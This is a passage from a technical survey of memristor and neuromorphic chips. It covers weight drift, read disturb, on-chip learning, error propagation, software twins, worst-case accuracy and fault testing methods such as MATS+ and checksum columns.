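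The contrast suggests that how a network's weights were written can matter as much as their values. It does not show that checking the conductance causes the loss, because the two versions also differed in pulse type and number of levels, and conductances written by set pulses can drift within hours even without reading. A third copy, written by set pulses and left unread for 25 hours, would help separate drift from read disturb.

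The test also covers little use, since a chip that reads its weights 1,000 times a second would reach 45,000 reads in 45 seconds. The published curves are moving averages over 50 measurements, which span almost three hours, so they would hide a brief drop in accuracy. The result is good evidence of stability over a day of occasional reads, but extending it to a year of continuous use requires a model of how read disturb builds up.

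Renaudineau and colleagues found only one earlier experiment that tracked accuracy after on-chip learning in memristors, and it lasted 60 hours. The roughly 48 days of retention reported for STELLAR were for weights that came from software and were written to the chip by program-and-verify. He and colleagues tested 16 conductance levels, with 256 devices each, for 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours) and saw no obvious systematic drift. These two results support using memristors for fixed weights, but they are weaker evidence for learned weights, because learning pulses can leave a device in a less stable state than careful programming does.

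### Chips that keep learning

A chip that continues to learn replaces old weights with new updates, so those weights need not last for months. But the chip must stay accurate while its surroundings change and its devices wear out. *An 8Mb Learning-Aware RRAM Compute-in-Memory Accelerator for Embodied Self-Supervised Learning*, a 2025 conference paper by Yan, Zhan and colleagues at Peking University, presents a resistive-memory (RRAM) chip for this purpose. The team used it in a four-legged robot that learns which ground it can cross. The robot learns from camera images and feedback from its other sensors, so no person has to label the data.

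The chip writes each weight with a strong pulse that moves the conductance close to the target, then adjusts it with weak pulses. A circuit stops the strong pulse once the current reaches a set value. The team had found that devices relax more after writing if the last pulse caused a large change. With small final steps, the average error was below 2% after 100 seconds, and the relative error after 1,000 seconds was about half that of conventional program-and-verify. These tests were short compared with the month-long ones above, but they may be long enough for weights that the chip updates often.

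Learning writes to some devices far more often than others. In a typical network, about 5% of the memristors took up half of the writing time, and the most heavily used one received 26,000 writes, almost 30 times the average. The chip counts the writes to each row and column, and from time to time it swaps heavily used rows and columns with lightly used ones. This reduced the highest count to about 2,100. Yan and colleagues estimate that swapping extends the life of the chip from 0.3 to 3.5 years, but they extrapolated both figures linearly from simulated write counts. Devices whose behaviour changes with wear could fail earlier or later.

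Exchanging rows and columns also makes the chip harder to inspect. The same weight may be in one memristor in January and another in March, so an engineer needs a record of the exchanges to compare two measurements of the array.

In the robot experiment, accuracy fell briefly when the robot moved from indoors to an outdoor area it had not seen. Accuracy recovered after the robot adapted, and was higher when the robot later returned to the first outdoor area. Without learning, accuracy rose and fell with the surroundings. The experiment shows that learning on the chip can compensate for a change of scene. But the robot went through only one sequence of places, so the experiment does not show whether accuracy would recover as quickly, or the decisions would be the same, in a second run or with a second robot.

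It also shows why stability needs a different definition for a chip that learns. On its return, the robot judged the same ground better than before, so a test that required the original outputs would count the improvement as a fault. A minimum-accuracy test would pass the chip, but might also pass one that had become worse on a few important kinds of ground.

This difficulty remains with digital memory. The network on Loihi 2 learned the 40 kinds of object one after another, and its accuracy on each fell by an average of 13 points from its best value to its final one. Ordinary fine-tuning, which has no protection against forgetting, lost 65 points. The chip never changed a stored prototype after writing it, so the losses can only come from later prototypes, some of which resemble older objects closely enough to fire first. Checking the old weights would therefore not reveal that the chip's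 answers had changed.

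## Predicting the output of a changing chip

Four things limit how well an engineer can predict what a changing chip will output next month. The engineer may know the chip's present state only roughly, and some of the changes to that state are random. Nobody knows exactly which inputs the chip will receive in the meantime. The network may also amplify a tiny error in a predicted weight enough to change the answer.

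| | Present state | Random changes | Effect of future inputs on the weights | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights in analogue devices | Known roughly | Drift and noise | Small (read disturb) | Yes |
| Learning in analogue devices | Known roughly | Drift, noise and every update | Large | Yes |
| Learning in digital memory | Known exactly | None, if the chip logs its random seeds | Large | Yes, when inputs differ |

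### What a deterministic model leaves open

A deterministic model gives exactly one result for each starting state and sequence of inputs, but the engineer still has to supply both. Suppose that a weight follows the rule

w_new = w + 0.1 · (u − w),

where u is an input signal of +1 or −1. The rule contains no randomness. If the engineer knows only that the weight starts between 0.4 and 0.6, then after ten inputs of +1 it will be between 0.79 and 0.86. After ten inputs of −1, it will be between −0.51 and −0.44. Without knowing the inputs, the engineer cannot even predict the weight's sign.

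A prediction for a chip that learns must therefore either be conditional on the chip's inputs or average over the inputs it is likely to receive. This applies to digital chips such as Loihi 2 too. An engineer with a full log can reproduce every past weight on the chip, but next month's weights depend on objects not yet presented to it.

### How errors add up

The combined effect of weight errors on an output matters more than the error in any single weight. For example, if a unit has 256 inputs, all equal to 1, and its weights have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, many of the errors cancel and the output error has a standard deviation of √256 × 0.02 = 0.32. With the same error in every weight, the standard deviation would be 256 × 0.02 = 5.12, sixteen times as large.

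Real errors usually lie between these extremes. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation is

σ_out = σ · √(n · (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)),

where n is the number of inputs and σ the error of one weight. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the output error from 0.32 to 0.60. Suppose that the correct output is 1 above the level at which the decision changes, and that the errors follow a normal distribution. With independent errors, about one chip in 1,100 gets this input wrong. With a correlation of 0.01, about one in 20 does.

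A warm chip or a slightly thicker oxide layer can cause correlated errors. *On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a model in which all devices on one chip share a shift, and neighbouring devices also share local variations. A differential pair removes a shift that adds the same amount to both conductances, but not one that multiplies both by the same factor. Finding out how much the shared shift varies requires measurements on several chips, because it affects all the devices on one chip together, even if a thousand are measured.

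In simulations for *Uncertainty Modeling of Emerging Device-based Computing-in-Memory Neural Accelerators* (2021), device errors changed a network's outputs by amounts that followed a normal distribution. An engineer can then describe the output error by its averages, spreads and correlations. But the finding is empirical, and the paper leaves a mathematical proof to future work. A normal distribution that fits most of the results may also fit the rare, large errors badly.

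### How a network amplifies differences

An error in one layer becomes an error in the input of the next. Ten layers that each multiply the error by 0.8 shrink it to about a tenth, but ten that each multiply it by 1.5 make it about 58 times as large. *CorrectNet* (2022) gives this amplification as one reason the 16-layer network VGG16 lost more accuracy from weight errors than the much shallower LeNet-5, although the two networks differ in more than depth.

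A common measure of amplification is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a network's output and the change in its input that caused it. Rudge, Dold and colleagues (2025), in *Memristor-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications*, estimated it for a simulated network that steers a spacecraft. Each unit in the network applies the function sin(ω₀ · x), and a larger ω₀ makes it respond more steeply. With ω₀ = 30, the estimate was 1,548; with ω₀ = 1, it was 355; and with ω₀ = 0.01, it was 3. The network with ω₀ = 0.01 was initially less accurate than the one with ω₀ = 1 but withstood drift much better.

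With ω₀ = 1, performance deteriorated quickly from about half a second after the weights were written. An earlier version of the network, with smoother units, started with a larger error that grew more slowly. Rudge, Izzo and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors*, found that after 48 hours of simulated drift the earlier version's error had doubled with phase-change memory and risen 1.5 times with resistive memory. A network chosen for its accuracy on the first day could therefore be the harder one to predict later. The Lipschitz constant is only a rough guide to this, because it describes how the network responds to changed inputs, not changed weights. The team also estimated it from samples, which can miss the places where the output changes fastest.

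In spiking networks, firing thresholds can also amplify small differences. *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues, 2026) mainly covers whether an attacker can reconstruct private data from such a network, but it also reports how simulated faults affect the network's accuracy on handwritten digits. Without added faults, the memristor version scored 95.9%, compared with 96.3% in software.

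| Added fault | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Conductance drift | −0.3 |
| Noise in the neurons' thresholds | −14.4 |
| Noise in the weights | −17.0 |
| Bit errors in the weights | −22.9 |
| Constant shift of the thresholds | −25.7 |

The results show that this network loses little accuracy when the drift exponent is below about 0.05. The table does not show that drift is the least harmful fault in general, because the team chose the strength of each fault and picked some strengths to give similar losses of accuracy.

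Drift and threshold shifts are also more closely related than they appear in the table. If all devices share one drift exponent, every weight shrinks by the same factor. In neurons like these, which subtract the threshold after each pulse, this has the same effect as raising all the thresholds. With an exponent of 0.005, drift from one second to one year after writing would be equivalent to raising the thresholds by about 9%.

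### What averaging can remove

Rudge, Dold and colleagues reduced noise by temporal averaging, in which the chip calculates each layer's output several times and passes the average on. Averaging N repeats reduces independent noise by a factor of √N, so 64 repeats reduce it to an eighth.

Averaging after every layer works better than averaging only the final answer, because a nonlinear unit turns noise in its input into a bias that later averaging cannot remove. If the input of a sine unit has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the unit's average output is about 12% too small. Averaging 64 readings of the input first reduces the bias to 0.2%.

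The benefit depended on the task. A second network learned the density of the asteroid Eros from its gravity. With one device pair per weight and no averaging, it learned nothing useful and ended with an error of 0.36. Four pairs per weight reduced the error to 0.066, and 64 repeats reduced it to 0.007, compared with 0.003 on a digital processor. For the steering network, averaging reduced the error only slightly, from about 0.02 to 0.01.

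One possible reason is that averaging removes only errors that differ between repeats. If a conductance has drifted by 5%, averaging 64 reads gives a precise value that is still 5% off. Repeats also take time and energy, and add to read disturb.

### Device models and software twins

To predict how learning will change a chip, an engineer needs a model of how its devices respond to pulses. This can be a compact device model, a short set of equations (such as VTEAM) with constants fitted to measurements, or a lookup table of conductance changes measured from many starting values. *XBTorch* (Yousuf, Glasmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that accepts both.

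XBTorch converts each weight to a conductance and each gradient to a whole number of pulses, rounding up or down at random. A gradient equivalent to 3.4 pulses, for example, has a 60% chance of becoming three pulses and a 40% chance of becoming four. The device model then calculates the new conductance, and the simulator converts it back to a weight. XBTorch does not track a fixed set of physical devices when it simulates training, so the results describe typical hardware better than one particular chip. It does keep a complete array in memory when it simulates inference.

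Testing such a model requires pulses and devices not used to fit it. A model of random changes cannot predict the exact effect of each pulse, but its stated uncertainty can be checked. If it gives 90% ranges, about 90% of new measurements should fall inside them. The test should include long series of pulses, because small errors in the average step accumulate over them.

Another method, which Renaudineau and colleagues used in one of their simulations, is to replay recorded traces of individual devices' conductance after every pulse. Replay keeps oddities that a fitted formula would smooth out, such as conductance that changes in the wrong direction. But a trace covers only the pulses that were applied, so a series of resets cannot show how the device would have responded to a set pulse halfway through. The same device would also produce a somewhat different trace the next time. The natural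 test is to train the physical array with the same data and check whether its accuracy, and preferably each of its individual answers, falls within the spread of the simulated runs.

A software twin is a simulation of one particular chip that uses readings from the chip to correct itself. Suppose the twin predicts a conductance of 50 µS with a standard deviation of 2 µS, and a reading with a standard deviation of 1 µS gives 53 µS. The best combination of the two, if both errors are independent and normally distributed, weights each by its reliability:

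estimate = 50 + 2²/(2² + 1²) · (53 − 50) = 52.4 µS.

The new standard deviation is 0.9 µS, smaller than that of either source. This calculation is one step of a Kalman filter, a standard method in navigation. If the device then receives 100 learning pulses, each with a random error of 0.2 µS, the uncertainty grows to 2.2 µS, and the twin needs another reading. The engineer can choose how often to read the chip by deciding how much uncertainty is acceptable.

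The engineer also uses the readings to test the twin, comparing each one with the prediction before making a correction. If the differences are larger than expected, or mostly in one direction, the model is wrong or the device has changed. A twin that receives only the chip's outputs takes fewer resources to run, but it cannot detect changes that leave those outputs the same, such as changes along the blind directions that Nguyen and Vu found. For a digital learning chip, the twin is a replay, and any difference indicates a fault or an incomplete log.

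### Reading out a state and copying it

A chip that stores a million weights in differential pairs has two million devices. Reading them one at a time, at one microsecond each, takes two seconds. If the chip keeps learning, it will have changed before the last reading, so the owner should pause learning before starting to read.

Copying the state to another chip introduces read and write errors. With standard deviations of 1 µS for reading and 2 µS for writing, each copied conductance is off by about 2.2 µS and each differential pair by about 3.2 µS. If 100 µS represents a weight of 1, this is an error of 0.032 per weight. In the example with 256 inputs, the copy's output would then differ from the original's by about 0.5.

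In *Neuromorphic Navigation in Static and Dynamic Environments with Dual-Timescale Neuron-Astrocyte Memory*, Tsybina, Antonova and colleagues (2026) tested how well a crossbar reproduces the behaviour of weights trained in software. They trained a small spiking network ten times to find its way across a 6-by-6 grid, starting from different random weights each time. They then wrote each of the ten sets of 120 weights to a physical array and ran it ten times. The median path was 14 steps, about as long as in software, and 7 steps with an added short-term memory that discourages returning to recently visited cells. The learning took place outside the chip, so the experiment tested fixed weights in analogue devices.

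The experiment supports predictions of typical path length better than predictions of single decisions, because the network's input spikes are random, so two runs can differ even in software. Two paths of 14 steps may also visit different cells.

The team's method of writing the weights could produce errors in the same direction. A first stage brought each conductance to within 10% of its target. In the second, reset pulses lowered the conductance to the target or below, and set pulses then raised it to the target or above. Apart from read noise, every device therefore ends slightly too high. The final steps may be too small for this to matter, but on an array with many inputs such errors would add up like those in the 5.12 example.

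Even copying one chip's conductances perfectly to another would not make the two chips identical, because the second chip's devices respond differently to learning pulses. The two chips might produce almost the same outputs at first and then diverge, unlike two digital learning chips that start from the same complete saved state and receive the same inputs.

### Average accuracy and worst cases

Researchers usually predict how a whole production run will perform by simulating thousands of chips with random weight errors and averaging their accuracy. Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), at the University of Notre Dame, showed in *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* that worst-case accuracy can be much lower than this average. They assumed that program-and-verify keeps every weight within 0.03 of its target, then searched for the combination of errors within that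 limit that reduces accuracy the most. Their method replaces the number of correct answers, which changes in jumps, with a smooth score and follows the gradient of that score.

| Network and task | Accuracy without errors (%) | Lowest of 100,000 random draws (%) | Directed search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 99.12 | 97.34 | 7.35 |
| ResNet-18, 10 kinds of object | 95.14 | 88.77 | 0.00 |
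| VGG-16, 1,000 kinds of object | 71.59 | 66.43 | 0.06 |

For ResNet-18 classifying ten kinds of object, the directed search took 20 minutes and the random draws took 90 hours. The damaged LeNet's average confidence was 0.90 for wrong answers and 0.47 for right ones.

The stated limit allows these worst cases, but they are extremely unlikely if the errors are independent. In the example with 256 inputs, the chance that all the errors are positive is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and LeNet has tens of thousands of weights. The random draws are more informative about ordinary manufacturing. Since none of 100,000 simulated ResNet-18 chips scored below 88.77%, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 chips in 100,000 would do so. That estimate holds only if the simulation describes the errors correctly, and it could be far too optimistic if the errors have a shared cause that the model omits. The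 directed search matters most when someone might change the weights on purpose, or when a guarantee must cover every error within the limit.

Yan and colleagues recommended testing the accuracy of every chip instead of a random sample. They also tried two ways to improve the worst case. For ResNet-18 classifying ten kinds of object, the limit on weight errors had to fall from 0.03 to 0.005 to keep the worst-case accuracy loss within about five percentage points, and writing weights that precisely would be very slow. Training the network on the worst errors the search could find raised worst-case accuracy to 98.3% for LeNet, but only to 34.8% for ResNet-18.

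The group later looked for a more practical target. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work and recommends the k-th percentile, the accuracy that only the worst k% of chips fall below. With k = 1, this describes poor chips without depending on a combination of errors that may never occur. But in a production run of a million, 10,000 chips would still fall below it, so a safety-critical product would need a much smaller k or a test of each chip.

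Qin and colleagues describe two ways to raise this figure. One trains the network with random weight errors but caps each error at a set value, because rare large errors would otherwise dominate training. The other, called SWIM, estimates how much an error in each weight would harm the network, then applies program-and-verify to the most sensitive weights first until the accuracy is high enough. Choosing the largest weights instead worked poorly, because a weight's size is only weakly related to the harm that an error in it would do.

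All of these figures describe chips just after their weights were written. In a chip that learns, the weights that were most sensitive at the factory may not be the most sensitive a month later.

### When a device forgets its starting state

Some results favour predictability. Under certain signals, a memristor forgets its starting state, and an engineer no longer needs to know it. The model without thresholds described under read disturb shows why:

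dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ_S(V) − x/τ_R(V).

Take two identical devices with different states and apply the same voltage to both. If d is the difference between their states, subtracting one equation from the other gives

dd/dt = −(1/τ_S(V) + 1/τ_R(V)) · d.

The difference between the two devices' states shrinks at every voltage. If a periodic signal removes 20% of the difference per cycle, about 1% is left after 20 cycles, and both devices then follow the same repeating path. Alon Ascoli, Ronald Tetzlaff and colleagues analysed this behaviour in a tantalum-oxide memristor in 2016 and called it the history erase effect. By contrast, two of Chua's ideal memristors keep their initial difference as long as the same current flows through both.

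Forgetting also limits the build-up of random errors. If each cycle adds an independent error of 0.02 and nothing fades, the total reaches about 0.2 after 100 cycles. If 20% of the accumulated error fades in each cycle, the total levels off at about 0.033.

An engineer can predict a device's state without knowing its starting state only if three conditions hold. The signal must be strong enough to change the state, because at zero volts a good memory device may retain its starting state for years. The engineer must know the signal and how the device responds to it, since two devices with different time constants settle on different paths. The device must also have only one stable response to the signal, because if it has two, the starting state determines which one it follows.

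These conditions make forgetting useful when preparing a device but a problem when the device must store a trained weight, because the signal that erases the unknown state also erases the weight. Calibration by alternating pulses relies on the same effect. In the earlier example with steps of α = 0.01, 100 pairs of pulses reduce the gap between weights that start at +0.5 and −0.5 to 0.13.

### Equations for whole networks

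Memristors in a connected circuit influence each other, because a change in one redistributes the voltage across the others. For a simple type of memristor, Francesco Caravelli, Fabio Traversa and Massimiliano Di Ventra derived one equation for a network of any shape in 2017. It assumes that resistance falls in a straight line from R_off to R_on as the state x goes from 0 to 1, and that the current drives the change of state:

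dx/dt = −αx + (1/β) · (I − χΩX)⁻¹ · ΩS.

Here x lists all the memristors' states, X is the diagonal matrix of those states, I is the identity matrix, and S lists the voltage sources in series with the memristors. The matrix Ω describes the wiring and enforces Kirchhoff's laws. The constant α is the rate at which the devices lose their stored state, β sets how strongly current changes that state, and χ = (R_off − R_on)/R_off.

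Some conclusions from the equation hold for any wiring. Because R_on is greater than zero, χ is less than 1 and the inverse matrix always exists, so the present states and voltages fully determine the next change. If the states do not decay (α = 0), some combinations of them never change, whatever the applied voltages. For example, the same current flows through two memristors in series, so if their states start at 0.3 and 0.5, they stay 0.2 apart until one reaches the end of its range. If the states do decay, such differences shrink by the factor e^(−αt), so with α = 0.1 per second, 5% is left after 30 seconds.

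One can also derive a condition under which the whole network forgets its starting state:

χ · |S| / (β · (1 − χ)²) < α,

where |S| is the square root of the sum of the squared source voltages. In words, the devices must forget faster than the voltages can amplify a difference. If R_off is twice R_on, the condition allows |S| up to 0.5αβ. If R_off is a hundred times R_on, the limit is about 5,000 times lower. A network above the limit may still forget its starting state, but this argument no longer guarantees it.

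Real devices fit the assumptions only loosely, because they have thresholds, nonlinear responses and random steps, and their constants differ from one device to the next. The equation also adds little for an ideal crossbar, where each device receives the voltage of its row regardless of its neighbours. It is more relevant to passive networks, such as tangles of nanowires, in which no circuit fixes the voltage across each device. An engineer can test the prediction on such a network by starting it from several states, applying the same signal each time and measuring how quickly the outputs converge.

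## Testing chips for faults before and during use

A prediction can fail because its model is wrong or because part of the chip is broken. Manufacturers test chips for broken parts before selling them, and a chip in a car or a medical device may need more tests during its life. *Advanced Testing and Reliability Enhancements for RRAMs* (Xun, 2025) uses the standard terms defect, fault and error. A defect is an unintended physical difference from the design, such as a break in a wire. A fault is an abstract description of what the defect does, such as "this cell always reads 1". An error is a wrong result that follows from a fault.

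### How a memory test works

Nobody can test a memory with every pattern it could hold, since even 300 bits have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Engineers instead write down a fault model, a list of the faults they want to catch, and design a sequence of writes and reads that would reveal each of them. A simple sequence called MATS+ has three steps:

1. Write 0 to every cell.
2. Go through the cells in ascending order. Read each one, expecting 0, then write 1 to it.
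3. Go through them in descending order. Read each one, expecting 1, then write 0 to it.

A cell stuck at 1 fails in step 2, and a cell stuck at 0 fails in step 3. If two addresses lead to the same cell by mistake, writing 1 to the first also changes what the second returns, so the second fails in step 2. The sequence can miss a cell that changes from 0 to 1 but not back, because no step reads the final zeros.

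The MATS+ test needs five operations per cell, so testing a million cells at 100 nanoseconds per operation takes half a second. According to Xun, many tests from before the 1980s needed a number of operations proportional to the square of the memory's size. A trillion operations, the square of a million, would take about 28 hours at the same speed.

The usual measure of a test's quality is its coverage, the share of the modelled faults that it detects. A formula published by Williams and Brown in 1981 estimates how many faulty chips still pass:

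share of faulty chips among those that pass = 1 − Y^(1 − T),

where Y is the share of chips made without any fault and T is the coverage. If 90% of chips are fault-free, a test with 94% coverage lets through about 6,300 faulty chips per million sold, and one with 99.9% coverage about 105. The formula treats faults as independent and equally likely, and it ignores any fault missing from the model. That omission can be serious. Xun reports that in the late 1990s, large-scale tests of memory chips turned up many defects that the known fault models could not explain.

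### Faults particular to resistive memory

A conventional memory cell holds 0, 1 or an undefined value in between. Xun uses five states for resistive memory because a device can also end up far outside its normal range. The conductances below are illustrative.

| State | Conductance | What an ordinary read returns |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely low | Below 1 µS | 0 |
| 0 | 1 to 20 µS | 0 |
| Undefined | 20 to 80 µS | 0 or 1, unpredictably |
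| 1 | 80 to 150 µS | 1 |
| Extremely high | Above 150 µS | 1 |

An ordinary read compares the current with one reference value, so it cannot tell all five states apart. A circuit that compares the current with four references can distinguish them, but it takes up more area. Xun lists several special circuits for such faults, including one that compares the current with several references in parallel.

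A device in an extreme state still returns the right bit, but it may be about to get stuck. *Locally rewritable codes for resistive memories* (2016) attributes a device stuck at high conductance to a filament so wide that the reset pulse can no longer break it. A device gets stuck at low conductance when the change in its oxygen vacancies becomes irreversible. Devices can get stuck at the factory if power is poorly controlled during forming. Later, once a device starts to overshoot during set or reset, each overshoot makes the next one worse.

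Intermittent faults are harder to find. If a device ends up in the wrong state after 1% of writes, a test with ten writes has about a 10% chance of catching it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 writes.

Most earlier tests for resistive memory modeled a defect as an ordinary resistor added at the device's terminals. This works for broken or touching wires, but not for damage inside the device, whose resistance is nonlinear and depends on its history. Xun argues that such tests miss defects and reject good chips. The alternative, device-aware testing, starts with measurements of defective devices. Engineers add the defect's effects to the equations that describe the device, fit those equations to the measurements, and simulate the array to see which faults appear. They then design a test for those faults.

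Xun applied this method to devices that a reset pushes too far and to devices with too few ions at an internal interface. The thesis combines tests for these faults and for ordinary wiring defects in one framework. The device models use industrial measurements from STMicroelectronics, but the checks of the framework itself were simulations.

A device that stores an analogue weight needs another fault model, because any conductance in its range can be correct. A reading of 50 µS indicates a fault only if the target was different, such as 70 µS. A device stuck at 50 µS passes if that is its target, so a thorough test must write at least two levels. The test must also tolerate normal variation, because a strict limit would reject many healthy devices. Sadoun, Farsa and colleagues (2026), in *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors*, put this variation at 5 to 30% of resistance for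 most devices.

### Which faults matter to a network

A network may work well with some broken devices, so rejecting every chip that has one would be wasteful. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* argues that storing each weight in a differential pair of devices squares the fault rate. If 1% of devices are faulty, both devices are faulty in only 0.01% of weights, and in the other affected weights the working device can compensate.

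A pair of devices cannot always make up for a fault in one of them. In a chip with a million weights, about 100 would have two faulty devices, but about 19,800 would have one. If the positive device of a pair is stuck at zero, the weight can take any negative value but no positive one, so the fault does harm only if the network needs a positive weight there. The same design also includes spare columns, which can replace columns with too many such weights.

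Tests for whole networks concentrate on critical faults, which are those that change the network's answers. The simplest approach is to select inputs that reveal these faults from the data the network already uses. *Compact Functional Testing for Neuromorphic Computing Circuits* ranks inputs to a spiking network by the difference in spike count between the two leading answers. If an image produces 41 spikes for "4" and 39 for "9", a fault that removes three spikes from the winner changes the answer. The same fault would not change the answer for an image with counts of 60 and 5. About ten inputs chosen this way detected nearly all critical faults.

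Inputs designed for testing can work better than ordinary ones. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2024), in *Minimum Time Maximum Fault Coverage Testing of Spiking Neural Networks*, optimise an input to activate faults and make their effects reach the output. Because the optimisation avoids simulating every fault at every step, creating a test takes hours instead of days. The test is as long as a few ordinary inputs and runs in seconds instead of minutes.

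Small devices have little memory for stored tests. *ITC 2025*, the programme of that year's IEEE International Test Conference, includes a method presented by Dina Moussa that chooses test inputs to fit a given memory limit. The method reached 100% coverage, but this figure, like the others, counts only modelled faults. A network test can therefore detect every modelled stuck neuron and still miss a slow shift in all the weights.

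Another approach is to test the parts separately. In *Self-Testing Analog Spiking Neuron Circuit*, El-Sayed, Camuñas-Mesa and colleagues added a simple ramp generator and a small digital block to an analogue neuron so that the chip itself can test the neuron. In *Efficient Built-In Self-Test Strategy for Neuromorphic Hardware Based On Alarm Placement*, Mustafazade, Das and Kandasamy (2024) compared observed with expected spikes only at the smallest set of neurons that can identify the faulty one. This is possible because a fault in one neuron affects others downstream.

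Someone may also cause faults on purpose. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) surveys such attacks and distinguishes those that researchers tried on physical chips from those they only simulated. Coverage, the share of possible faults that a test detects, is a poorer guide to how well the test guards against attacks than against random faults. A test that misses 1% of faults may be adequate when faults occur at random but offer no protection against an attacker who can choose a fault from that 1%.

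### Checksums on crossbar outputs

A checksum can reveal an error for any input, even when the correct answer isn't known. The crossbar from the opening section had conductances of 100 and 300 µS in its first row and 400 and 50 µS in its second. If a third column stores the sum of each row, 400 and 450 µS, its current should always equal the sum of the other two. With inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts, the first two columns carry 60 and 65 µA, and the third carries 125 µA.

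If the 300 µS device loses a tenth of its conductance, the second column falls to 59 µA. The two columns then total 119 µA, 6 µA less than the checksum. A second checksum, which counts the first column once and the second column twice, can locate the error. It carries 190 µA, but the measured currents give 60 + 2 × 59 = 178 µA, which is 12 µA less. Dividing this difference by the first one gives 12/6 = 2, so the error is in the second column. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes this method for digital processors, assuming at most one error per row of results. Even digital checks need a tolerance, because rounding makes the checksum differ slightly from the sum of the results.

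Analogue checks need a much larger alarm threshold. Suppose an array has 256 columns, each with an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 µA. The error in their sum then has a standard deviation of 8 µA. An alarm set at three standard deviations, or 24 µA, would go off falsely about once in 370 calculations and would still miss a 6 µA error.

The checksum column adds its own error. One device cannot hold the sum of 256 conductances, so it must store a scaled-down version, such as their average. An error of 1 µS in that device then counts as 256 µS in the sum. Checking groups of 16 columns reduces this to 16 µS but requires 16 checksum columns. Analogue error-correcting codes use more elaborate combinations of columns to separate large errors from tolerable ones. *A New Class of Geometric Analog Error Correction Codes* (2026) proposes codes of this kind for crossbars, and *Tight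 Lower Bounds on The Single-Error Detection Threshold for Analog Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) proves limits on how small a single error such codes can reliably detect.

*Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* lists drift among the faults that checksum columns catch, but this holds only for uneven drift. If every device, including those in the checksum column, loses a tenth of its conductance, the column currents fall to 54 and 58.5 µA and the checksum current falls to 112.5 µA. The checksum still equals the sum of the columns, so the check passes even though every output has changed.

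### Periodic tests in the field

Peltekis, Nicopoulos and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays*, tested a digital grid of multipliers and adders each time it loaded a new group of weights. The first of their four test inputs is all ones, so each column outputs the sum of its weights. If a column's weights are 3, −1 and 4, the output is 6, and adding a stored reference of −6 gives zero.

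The second test makes the column calculate −6 − 1 = −7, which in binary is 6 with every bit flipped. An output bit stuck at 0 or 1 is therefore wrong in one of these two tests. The other two tests check the registers that select inputs and those that pass inputs along a row.

The tests do not alter the weights, and they add 0.5 to 2% to the running time and 3% to the chip's area. In simulations of an array of 8 by 8 units, they detected about 94% of faults for each of three image networks. For one network, they detected 88.7% after the first layer, and this share rose as more weights passed through the array. Most of the missed faults were in parts of the multipliers that these weights never activated. Passing the test is therefore evidence mainly that the chip works with the weights currently loaded, and the chip has to repeat the test when new weights are loaded.

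Other methods check the chip while it does its normal work. Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Model-Based Approach for Concurrent Testing of Neuromorphic Architecture*, compared the behaviour of neurons on an open-source processor design with a model's predictions. They report high coverage on three image tasks, with less computation than full duplication would need. *On-Line Testing of Neuromorphic Hardware* adds two small classifiers that estimate from spike counts whether the network's answer is likely to be right. If the result is uncertain, the chip processes the input again. The classifiers also flag unusual inputs that a fault-free network would get wrong, so an alarm does not prove that the hardware is faulty.

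### What learning does to a test

The reference output for a test input is correct only for particular weights. After the chip learns, the correct output may change, and the input may no longer expose the same faults. Test inputs like those of Raptis and Stratigopoulos would then need new reference outputs and a new estimate of how many faults they detect.

The column sums that Peltekis and colleagues use are easier to keep up to date in a chip with digital memory. If learning raises a weight by 2, the reference sum also changes by 2. The chip should calculate the new sum from the update command, because a sum calculated from the stored weights would include any error in them. The model in Kumar and colleagues' method would also need the latest weights, which a replay can supply.

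In analogue devices, the effect of an update is uncertain. If each of 256 devices in a column has received 100 learning pulses with a random error of 0.2 µS per pulse, the expected sum of their conductances is uncertain by 32 µS, so a 20 µS error in a single device would not stand out. A checksum column has the same problem, since its own update pulses will not change it by exactly the right amount. Tests that don't involve the weights, such as El-Sayed and colleagues' neuron test, avoid this problem but cannot find a faulty weight.

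**Training can compensate for some faults.** In *STDP-Trained Spiking Neural Network Reliability Assessment Through Fault Injections*, Jouni and Stratigopoulos (2025) simulated faults before, during and after a network learned to recognise handwritten digits using a rule based on spike timing. In some cases the network adapted to the fault through training, but in others it needed added protection. Stratigopoulos also says in a set of slides that training can overcome a fault that is already present, but that a fault that appears after training can be catastrophic.

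*Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* relies on compensation to route information around dead weights, but compensation uses up spare capacity without affecting test results. Suppose the positive device of a pair is stuck at 80 µS and the network needs a weight of +20 µS. Learning lowers the negative device to 60 µS, and every output is correct. If the network later needs +100 µS, the pair can reach only +80 µS.

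*SpikeFI* (2024), a software tool that can insert faults before, during or after training, helps designers find out which faults would not show in a network's outputs. Finding such a fault on a real chip requires checking the devices as well as the outputs. He and colleagues did this when they recorded which memristors no longer responded to pulses. A controller that reads each device after every update, as in the bear experiments, could find these faults without a separate test, because a device that failed to respond to 50 reset pulses in a row would appear in the log.

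**The test can alter the state.** A sequence such as MATS+ overwrites the memory. A digital chip can save its weights, run the test and restore them exactly, but an analogue chip can restore them only approximately. Each run also writes every cell three times. Running the test hourly adds about 26,000 writes per cell a year, or 2.6% of the life of a device rated for a million writes.

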